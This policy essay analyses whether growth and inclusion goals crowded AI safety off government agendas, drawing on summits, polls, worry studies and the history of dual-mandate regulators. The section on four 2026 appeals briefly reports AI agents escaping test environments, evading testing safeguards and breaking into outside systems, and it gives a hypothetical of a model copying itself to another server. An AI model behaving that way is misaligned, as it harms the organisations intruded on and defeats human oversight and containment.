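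India has been slower to set up its AI safety institute than to expand its computing capacity. The Mission aimed for 10,000 chips and had more than 45,000 by June 2026. In October 2026, more than two and a half years after the Mission began, the government had still not formally constituted the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that month that India had no safety benchmarks of its own. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece, warned that other countries would define safety for the developing world if India waited.

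This contrast is better evidence about priority than the 0.2%. Setting up an institute is cheap, so cost can't explain the delay. One possible explanation is that a ministry can get chips by inviting bids from private suppliers, whereas several universities and departments sharing an institute have to agree on who runs it. But a government that considered the institute urgent could have settled that sooner.

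India's position then changed quickly. In September 2026 the ministry saw no reason to slow its AI push, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The government had argued for years that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough, but on 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month on a new AI law. In November NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who expected the paper in December and said that officials were considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models.

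Vaishnaw said, in Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, that the consultation paper for India's planned AI law would cover safety, cybersecurity and "especially ensuring that everyone benefits from AI". It would also cover skills. India's strongest move towards binding safety rules therefore also addresses inclusion, although a consultation paper is only an early step towards a law.

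### Displaced, or never there

Safety has had a small place in India's AI strategy from the beginning. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the March 2024 announcement, already lists tools for safe, trusted and ethical AI among the Mission's aims, almost two years before the New Delhi summit. The budget breakdown shows no sign that chips and start-ups replaced a larger safety programme.

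The guidelines are a more plausible case of declining attention to safety. Analytics Insight's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation* contrasts the final version with an earlier draft that included language on reducing risks. It quotes Ravindran, who led the drafting, as saying that the government avoided the word "regulation" so that nobody would see the guidelines as "something that throttles AI adoption". That would mean the government weakened the emphasis on safety for the sake of growth. But the evidence is one news site's brief comparison, and the final text kept its recommendations on incidents and loss of control.

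There is no earlier measurement for the African countries. Researchers could get better data by comparing the first and second editions of each country's strategy. Coders who don't know which edition came first would count the pages and the specific safety commitments, meaning those with a named body, a budget or a deadline. Annual spending and staff numbers would show whether governments acted on those commitments.

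Even if the share of text about safety fell between editions, a comparison group would be needed to tell whether added goals caused the fall. Suppose ten countries add several goals to their second strategy and safety drops from 8% of the text to 5%. In ten similar countries that add no goals, it drops from 8% to 6%. Only one of the three percentage points in the first group could be due to the added goals, because the share fell by two points without them. Faveri and Bhasin observe that newer strategies generally give more weight to safety frameworks, so the comparison might instead show safety's share rising more slowly where governments added goals.

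Such a study would still miss countries without a strategy, a group that Iluobe and Selvan say includes the overwhelming majority of African states. The promise of development may be the only reason these governments would write one, so the alternative to a strategy with little on safety may be no strategy.

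## Whether crowding was the cause, and why safety returned in 2026

Safety became a lower priority at the summits and in several governments during 2025, but declarations, laws and budgets can't show why, because governments adopted more growth goals at about the same time as the US administration changed and competition with China intensified. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying individuals. They give people one more thing to worry about and measure how their other worries change.

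### Worry spreads, but attention moves

The most familiar accusation of distraction in AI policy is that talk of human extinction draws concern away from other safety issues, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

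One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. The later studies also asked how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

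The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance. The second study did find a sign of crowding, as readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third study, which was larger, found no such drop.

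The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of crowding, in which each new worry pushes out an old one. They are less informative about growth goals. The article gives no regression estimate for the closest comparison, whether people who read about AI's benefits became less concerned about its risks, but Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could check. Participants also didn't have to choose among risks, since they could rate every one highly.

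*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, treats the finding as an example of a general rule. The essay accepts that one worry sometimes distracts from another, but recommends assuming that claims of such distraction are false. The rule may hold for worry but not for attention, which is the scarcer resource in most arguments about crowded agendas.

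The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study attention and worry separately. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so greater worry about one threat reduces worry about others. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested this using surveys, news and Twitter data from the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

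*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the work, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who grew more worried about COVID-19 tended to grow more worried about climate change too. Attention to terrorism fell along with attention to climate change, while attention to unemployment and the economy rose. The pandemic was visibly destroying jobs, so news about it naturally drew attention to the economy. Zhu found something similar for 1990, when news about the Gulf conflict increased concern about the recession.

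Other studies of the pandemic mostly agree that attention is limited, but they disagree about whether worry is. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished. The sample considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. By contrast, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, an effect that was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. However, tweets are an uncertain measure of worry, because people who are just as afraid of climate change as before may have stopped writing about it while everyone else is discussing the pandemic.

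For a government, the loss of attention to a risk may matter more than the fact that officials still worry about it. A minister can be as worried about engineered pathogens as she was last year and still not hold a meeting to address them. She also faces trade-offs that survey participants don't, because an hour spent on a data-centre deal can't be spent on pathogens. Her specialists, however, can keep working on the problem. The pandemic studies therefore fit the idea that crowding happens among leaders, but none of them observed leaders.

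### What voters say they want

Politicians who neglected safety in 2026 were not following public opinion, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about half consider promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer say the same about competing with China. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

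But people rated each aim separately, and most also called economic growth highly important. A poll that asks about one aim at a time has the same weakness as the headline experiments, because respondents never have to give up one aim for another. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 American adults conducted in mid-September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so politicians can cite the poll in support of either position. Both wishes can come true only if China also slows down or is far enough behind.

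The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) cites a question that posed the choice more directly, and Americans preferred human control to speed of development by eight to one. The figure appeared in coverage of a campaign for strict controls, and the question's wording can decide the answer. Few people will say that humans should lose control of AI, but many more might hesitate if asked whether to delay a new cancer treatment by a year while testers examined the model that designed it.

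The two September polls also came after a summer of AI incidents, so they can't show what voters thought earlier, when governments were dropping the word "safety" from declarations and the names of institutes. They do suggest that voters were receptive to leaders who raised safety that autumn.

### Four rival explanations

If crowding caused safety's decline, safety should have weakened roughly as the number of aims grew, other subjects should have weakened too, and safety should recover when the agenda gets shorter or officials get more time. Other explanations lead to different expectations.

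| Explanation | What it predicts that crowding does not |
|---|---|
| Competition between states | Governments resist measures that would slow them relative to a rival, such as a pause, but accept those that would not, such as incident reporting. The length of the agenda makes no difference. |
| A change of government | Safety falls abruptly at the handover, in that country and not in its neighbours. |
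| Lobbying | The clauses that would cost companies most disappear first, even from laws that deal only with safety. |
| The host's interests | Safety's place at a summit changes when the host or the host's priorities change, even if the number of themes stays the same. |

A change of government explains what happened in Washington better than crowding does. The federal AI agenda had not grown when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. But a change of leadership doesn't explain why the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the Commission had the same president as when the Act became law. The unfinished technical standards are part of the explanation there.

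Competition between states fits the American pattern of keeping tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons while opposing rules that might slow American companies. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Parmy Olson suggests that Washington probably refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 because of growing anxiety about China. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that rose to the top of the app charts. Britain also refused to sign, but rivalry with China does not explain its stated reason well. A government spokesperson told reporters that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

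The evidence on lobbying is suggestive. California's and New York's original frontier bills lost their toughest provisions, even though both bills were devoted to safety. One would expect this from lobbying but not from crowding. Yet a governor worried about jobs might have removed the same provisions without hearing from any company. To distinguish lobbying from a governor's own concerns, a researcher could compare the amendments with companies' written requests and check whether the governor's office adopted their wording.

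The host's interests are the hardest to separate from crowding, because hosts choose the themes. Macron used the 2025 Paris summit to make what Olson calls "a pitch to the world for French tech", and he also gave the programme more themes than Seoul's. A host who cares more about investment than safety can add themes until safety takes up little of the programme, without arguing against it. Crowding would then be real, but it would be the host's way of favouring other themes, and the same host might have left safety out of a shorter agenda altogether.

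Before the New Delhi summit, analysts warned that both its broad focus and the vague promises from earlier meetings made strong pledges unlikely, according to the Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. The United States then signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one, although New Delhi had more themes and the same administration was in office. The weakness of the New Delhi text can account for this reversal, which neither crowding nor a change of government can explain.

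### Four appeals in ten weeks

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Between 21 September and 23 November, governments, scientists and the UN made four international appeals about AI safety. Growth and inclusion were still on governments' agendas, which suggests that a full agenda is not enough to make safety a low priority.

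| Appeal | Backers at launch | Later backers | Notable absences | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | 32 countries and the Commission by 20 November | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (as of 22 September) | None |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | | Yann LeCun | None |
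| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | 17 countries by 20 November; 18 national leaders by 23 November | United States, China, Google and Meta (at launch) | None |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | | No negotiated text for governments to sign | None |

Norway and Finland led the first appeal as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It has three demands:

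1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

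The third demand revives the idea of thresholds from Seoul, which was absent from the Paris and New Delhi declarations. The word "mandatory" does not create a duty, because the signatories were only calling for one. Still, the Call for Control goes well beyond the New Delhi declaration on safety, and it also asks twice for wider access. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed it alongside those of Germany, Canada and Singapore.

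*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the two countries with the most advanced AI industries among the absentees. Most of the signatories have no frontier developer to restrain, so testing before release would place little burden on them. Their support is better evidence of concern than of willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The number of supporting countries grew from 20 to 32 in two months but remained far below the 89 that backed the New Delhi declaration, which called for much less.

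In their letter, the scientists asked for more than governments had. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the other signatories wanted developers to keep new frontier models "air-gapped" at first, meaning physically cut off from outside networks, CNA reported. If such a model found a flaw in its test environment, it would have no connection to anyone else's computers. The scientists also proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of significant security incidents, which it would eventually publish. They argued that voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord that six companies had signed in September, were not enough.

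LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and don't point to an existential threat. But this view gives little reason to reject containment standards, which are a common response to engineering failures. It is a stronger argument against proposals to slow AI development as a whole.

### Paris again, with a different subject

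Macron's November meeting is the most useful comparison because he had also hosted the 2025 summit in the same city. At the summit he presented five themes and an investment drive, and the statement barely mentioned frontier risk. In November he gathered about 50 people, mostly by video, to discuss the safety of advanced models.

The signatories made three main commitments: to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to improve early warning and incident reporting, and to hold each party responsible according to its role. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives more detail. Evaluators are to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, using the work of the international network of government testing institutes. Governments plan confidential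 channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Developers agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to strengthen their internal oversight.

For example, suppose a tester finds that a model can copy itself to another company's server. Under these commitments, the developer would warn governments early and have a way to interrupt the model. The tester would publish whatever was safe to release so that others could look for the same fault. But the signatories did not agree how dangerous a result would have to be before a developer must hold back a model. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes this lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. On this point the Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which required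 each company to set its own limit.

The list of governments also adds less than it seems to, because France was the only new country among the six at the launch. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already signed the Call for Control. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but their countries were not among the first signatories. Libnanews reported that Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that the European Union, which has the most developed law on the subject, had no official representative among the participants.

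The main addition was the ten developers that signed, including Cohere, Hugging Face and Sakana AI. Four civil society groups also signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists them as LawZero, SaferAI, Ifri and AI Safety Connect. Nicolas Miailhe, who had warned of dilution before New Delhi, co-founded AI Safety Connect.

The second Paris text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), still presents growth as a reason to act on safety. It calls the adoption of reliable AI an unprecedented driver of progress and describes its ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". But the signatories made no separate commitments on investment or jobs, so growth did not compete with safety for space among the commitments.

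Macron narrowed the agenda and safety recovered, which supports the crowding explanation. But he narrowed it because his priorities had changed after the incidents. The comparison rules out the host's identity as an explanation for the difference, but the host's current interests remain a strong explanation.

### Safety and access at Bridgetown

The Bridgetown summit is a better test of whether safety and inclusion can share an agenda, because its organisers included both in the programme. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes plans for about 150 participants, including AI companies, heads of safety institutes, an American diplomat and Chinese experts. One roundtable was to cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The programme did not include military uses of AI.

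At the close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, shared safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models. Countries would also get support to carry out these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wants members to develop the framework within a year.

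Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. A country that ignored it would face no penalty. Countries could use it to build their own AI safety systems. A small country, for example, might adopt the common testing methods, send two officials to learn them and require a supplier to show test results before a hospital buys its software.

The summit's requests on access were no firmer. The Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips, so that every country could get a basic level of computing power. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* records that Guterres sought $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building at the New Delhi summit. The fund was still only a proposal nine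 months later, when he renewed his call for it.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, showed how a demand for inclusion can also be a demand for safety. In an interview, she answered yes when asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said the power to stop using a model had to be a condition of the sale. Macron also argued in a video message that access to markets should depend on agreement to the Paris Call's principles. Countries that buy AI would then offer their custom in return for safety, which reverses the usual issue linkage, where they receive AI in return for accepting standards.

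Barbados alone is too small a market to impose such terms, and a developer could leave. Thirty-two countries acting together would have more influence, especially with the European Commission on their side. None of the four appeals created such a joint rule.

### What the return of safety says about crowding

Adding inclusion to an agenda need not displace safety. At Bridgetown, the organisers added access, languages and a proposed fund to a summit on AI safety, and safety remained the main subject. The Call for Control demanded wider access and used tougher language on testing than any of the four declarations from the main summit series. In July, before either of them, Guterres had named safety first among four priorities at the UN's Global Dialogue, according to the UN transcript.

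However, all four appeals arose outside the main summit series, which fits the argument that safety needs its own venue. The scientists wrote their own letter, the second Paris meeting was largely about one subject, and the UN called a special summit instead of leaving the matter to its broader Dialogue. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recommended dedicated processes like these after the first Paris summit.

Timing is a simpler explanation for why governments made their appeals outside the summits. The New Delhi summit had ended by February 2026 and the next, in Geneva, is not until June 2027, so governments that wanted to respond in the autumn had to do so elsewhere. Some of them also chose crowded occasions. Norway and Finland released their appeal during one of the busiest weeks in diplomacy, and Macron held his meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The location of the appeals is therefore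 weaker support for separate venues than it first appears.

The pattern of absences suggests that competition between states was a bigger obstacle than crowding. The United States and China stayed out of both intergovernmental appeals at launch, including the Paris Call, which had a narrow subject and few participants. If crowding had been the main obstacle, a short agenda should have made it easier to get their agreement. The United States accepted a voluntary accord with its own companies that September, so it did not oppose every safety measure.

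How far safety returned depends on the measure. Official language changed a great deal within ten weeks, and some companies made new promises. But the appeals created no legal duties, and their proposals for an international body and a capacity fund were unfunded. Anyone who thinks the New Delhi declaration was too weak to count as progress on safety has reason to be cautious about these texts too, even though their demands are stronger.

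### How long a shock lasts

The AI incidents of 2026 were focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that move a problem up the agenda. Ministers in many countries got the same news at the same time, and it was easier to act on than a forecast because it was about something that had already happened. The incidents also made it riskier for politicians to neglect safety, because voters are more likely to blame someone who ignored a public warning. In the multitask model, the reward for effort on safety went up. Specialists already had evaluation methods, reporting schemes and proposals for institutions, so leaders who wanted to act did not have to start from nothing.

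Warnings alone had achieved less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) observe that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth, among other reasons. Concern rose more when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. A break-in at a real company is a present harm that also demonstrates part of what people fear from a model that escapes human control.

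Attention of this kind tends to be brief. Jarić (2023) notes that researchers have documented it fading on many global issues, including climate change and environmental disasters. Web searches for "climate change" rose sharply within days of Greta Thunberg's UN speech in September 2019. By the following summer they had fallen to new lows as the pandemic dominated the news, according to CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). The interval between the Call for Control and the Geneva summit is about the same.

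In an invented example where leaders' attention to AI safety peaks in September 2026 and then halves every three months, it would be at about 13% of its peak by June 2027 and about 4% by November 2027, when Guterres wants the UN framework finished. If it halved every six months, the figures would be 35% and 20%. Nobody has measured the true rate. Another serious incident would push attention up again, but drafting an international framework usually takes longer than a story stays in the news.

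Advocates can try to make attention last longer or get as much as possible done while it is high, as Jarić explains for conservation. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* recommends the first approach, through messages that connect a problem to the crises competing with it for attention. For AI, that would mean presenting safety as part of the debate about jobs or cyber defence. The second approach favours measures that keep working after leaders lose interest, such as a budget line, a permanent office or a legal duty to report incidents. The four appeals contained few such measures, and Guterres, who did much to promote the UN framework, leaves office at the end of December 2026.

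### What 2027 could reveal

The Geneva summit will bring safety back, alongside prosperity, to a summit series in which its place had shrunk. If governments there agree on shared thresholds or incident reporting, with a deadline and a named body to check progress, it will be hard to blame a broad agenda for what happened in Paris and New Delhi. A vague text would support the case for separate venues if the UN framework were advancing at the same time, but if the UN talks had also stalled, fading attention or rivalry between the major powers would be a more likely cause.

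Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 allows a comparison with the American one in 2026. Under American leadership, the G20 had a short agenda, and the White House opposed new bodies to oversee AI. Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront, and he has spoken of both cooperation on its risks and its promise for treating cancer and dementia. If the same members give safety much more attention under a different host, the host's interests will seem more important than the number of topics on the agenda, although the incidents of 2026 will have influenced the members too.

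The G20 also includes both the United States and China, so its negotiations can test the explanation based on rivalry. If that explanation is right, the two countries will accept measures that don't affect the race between them, such as a shared format for reporting incidents, and reject limits on what their companies may release. If they refuse even the reporting format, rivalry over speed can't be the whole explanation. If they accept a limit that binds them both, the main obstacle to an agreement many people thought impossible in 2025 was a lack of trust that both sides would keep it.

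## Regulators told to promote the industry they police

Some AI bodies already come close to having a dual mandate, which is a legal duty to both promote an industry and police it. The American testing centre also defends American companies against foreign rules, and India's electronics ministry subsidises AI and writes the guidelines for it. AI agencies are too young to show what happens when one body does both jobs for decades.

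In the multitask model, an official told to both promote and police an industry neglects safety if the two jobs compete for effort and growth is rewarded more. Governments have often followed this reasoning after a disaster and split the agency responsible. In *Structured to Fail* (2017), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan agrees that regulators with several purposes perform worse on average, but he doubts that conflicting goals are the main reason or that splitting agencies always helps. Aviation, nuclear power, food and offshore oil have been regulated long enough to test both positions.

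### Aviation lost the duty but kept the problem

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for promoting civil aviation as well as regulating its safety. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators, which become extremely hot when they go off, in a cargo hold without a smoke detector or extinguisher. Investigators blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. The FAA had rejected their earlier advice to require detectors and extinguishers in such holds because it thought the benefits didn't justify the cost.

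FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts how the crash led to criticism of the dual mandate. The duty to promote aviation may have made the FAA too sympathetic to airlines' concerns about cost. But a regulator without that duty also has to decide which precautions are worth the money, and it could have made the same mistake.

That October, Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which removed the duty to promote aviation. The change may have been mostly in wording. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, said lawmakers had replaced "promote" with "encourage" and noted that they did not intend to change how the agency worked. Her comment comes from a PBS text reposted in a pilots' forum thread, *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*.

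Two decades later, Boeing's new 737 MAX crashed twice in less than five months. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the Lion Air crash of October 2018 killed 189 people and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 killed 157. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual.

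*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examined how the aircraft won approval. The FAA delegates much of an aircraft's certification to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf but stay on the company's payroll. This spares the government from hiring a second set of specialists in every part of an airliner. But it gives the engineers a dual mandate of their own, because the company that pays them to decide whether the aircraft is safe also needs it finished.

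In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four. Some of the Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA. The committee's staff found several cases in which such arrangements kept the FAA from learning information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

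FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing even when the agency had the information, so delegation doesn't explain everything. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the finding that managers had "undercut the authority and judgment" of the agency's technical experts. Boeing was also under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and Congress had repeatedly pushed the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed the same month as the first crash.

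The MAX crashes show that removing a duty to promote the industry isn't enough to keep a regulator independent, but they don't show that the duty was harmless. If Schiavo was right, the FAA's promotional culture outlasted the duty, so nobody has observed how the agency would behave without that culture.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then capped Boeing's production, restricting the company's growth for the sake of safety. In September 2025 the agency allowed Boeing to resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself.

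Over a longer period, flying has become much safer while the industry has grown. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of being killed worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019, which would have meant almost 13,000 deaths at the earlier risk and about 330 at the later one.

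Safety and growth can therefore rise together for decades. Much of the improvement came before 1996, while the FAA still had its dual mandate, though the figures are worldwide and other countries had their own regulators. Airlines also have a commercial incentive for safety that much of AI lacks. Crashes mostly kill an airline's own customers rather than outsiders and are widely reported, so an airline with a poor record loses business.

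### Nuclear power separated the jobs, then brought growth back

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and ensure its safety. By the early 1970s, critics had complained for years that the commission's safety programmes weren't rigorous enough. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and energy research and development to a separate agency.

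Congress made this split without waiting for a disaster. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. Most of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, and the reorganization hadn't changed their habits. The accident led to changes in operator training, control rooms and emergency planning that the split alone had not brought about.

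Japan kept regulation and promotion much closer together. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It found that the plant's operator and the regulators had known the plant needed stronger protection, and that the industry had in effect captured its regulators.

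Carrigan describes the government's August 2011 plan for a new safety agency under the Environment Ministry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, had more independence than that plan proposed. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. Its predecessor's record makes such a refusal hard to imagine, although Fukushima had also changed what the public would tolerate. A 2023 law partly restored the priority of growth by giving the industry minister the power to approve operation beyond 40 years, while the authority continued to check the safety of ageing reactors.

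The United States has gone further in bringing economic aims back into regulation. In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that it would regulate efficiently and avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear technology. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025. The change falls short of a dual mandate because the NRC doesn't have to promote nuclear technology.

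President Trump asked for much more in an executive order of May 2025. He criticized the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks instead of efficiently promoting nuclear energy, although Congress had taken the job of promotion away from the regulator in 1974. He set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, told the NRC to reconsider its standards for radiation exposure, and gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

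The NRC had already changed before that deadline. A separate order in February 2025 had brought rules from independent agencies under White House review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. That December NRC staff completed their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27.

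The NRC may have sped up its reviews without weakening them, by cutting waiting time or repeated questions, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it instead left out checks that mattered. But a commissioner who has watched the president dismiss a colleague has a new reason not to delay a reactor. That pressure comes from the White House and would exist even if the law gave the NRC no economic aims.

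Supporters of the change reasonably complain that a regulator responsible only for safety may demand precautions that cause more deaths than they prevent. People blame the NRC if a reactor melts down, but hardly anybody blames it if a safe reactor never gets built and a coal plant keeps running. One remedy is to give the regulator some responsibility for the benefits of nuclear power. Another is for elected politicians to set the acceptable level of risk and let the regulator decide whether a design meets it.

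### Britain reorganised before its inquiry reported

Until 2000 Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after farmers and the food industry and was also largely responsible for food safety. In 1986 government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through feed containing the remains of other animals. Ministers repeatedly said British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

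In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in people. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union banned British beef exports, and the government had millions of cattle slaughtered. The ministry had wanted to protect farmers, but it oversaw one of the worst crises they had faced.

The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips only partly supports reading this as a dual-mandate failure. It found that the government had not lied and that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers. It concluded that officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and gave too much reassurance because they feared an alarmist overreaction. But it also found that officials restricted information about the new disease in early 1987, partly because they were worried about exports.

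A dual mandate could have contributed even if nobody decided to put farmers first. An official who spends most of the week with farmers hears in detail what a food scare would cost them, and may then demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. But a health ministry could also have underestimated a new disease.

The government opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. The agency's main purpose was to protect public health, and it was free to publish its advice. The reform was therefore more a response to lost public trust than to the inquiry's findings about the cause.

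The new agency could also relax precautions more credibly than the ministry could have. It advised that testing could replace the ban on eating cattle older than 30 months, and the government changed the rule in 2005. The EU lifted its export ban the following year. This supports the argument that trust in safety helps growth, although BSE had also become much rarer by then.

Dividing up food policy also caused problems. In 2010 the government moved responsibility for some food labelling and composition in England from the agency to the environment and food department. After tests found horsemeat in products sold as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that this split had led to confusion. Mislabelled meat could be a safety problem, a fraud or both, and different bodies dealt with safety and fraud.

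### Offshore oil split an agency and put it back together

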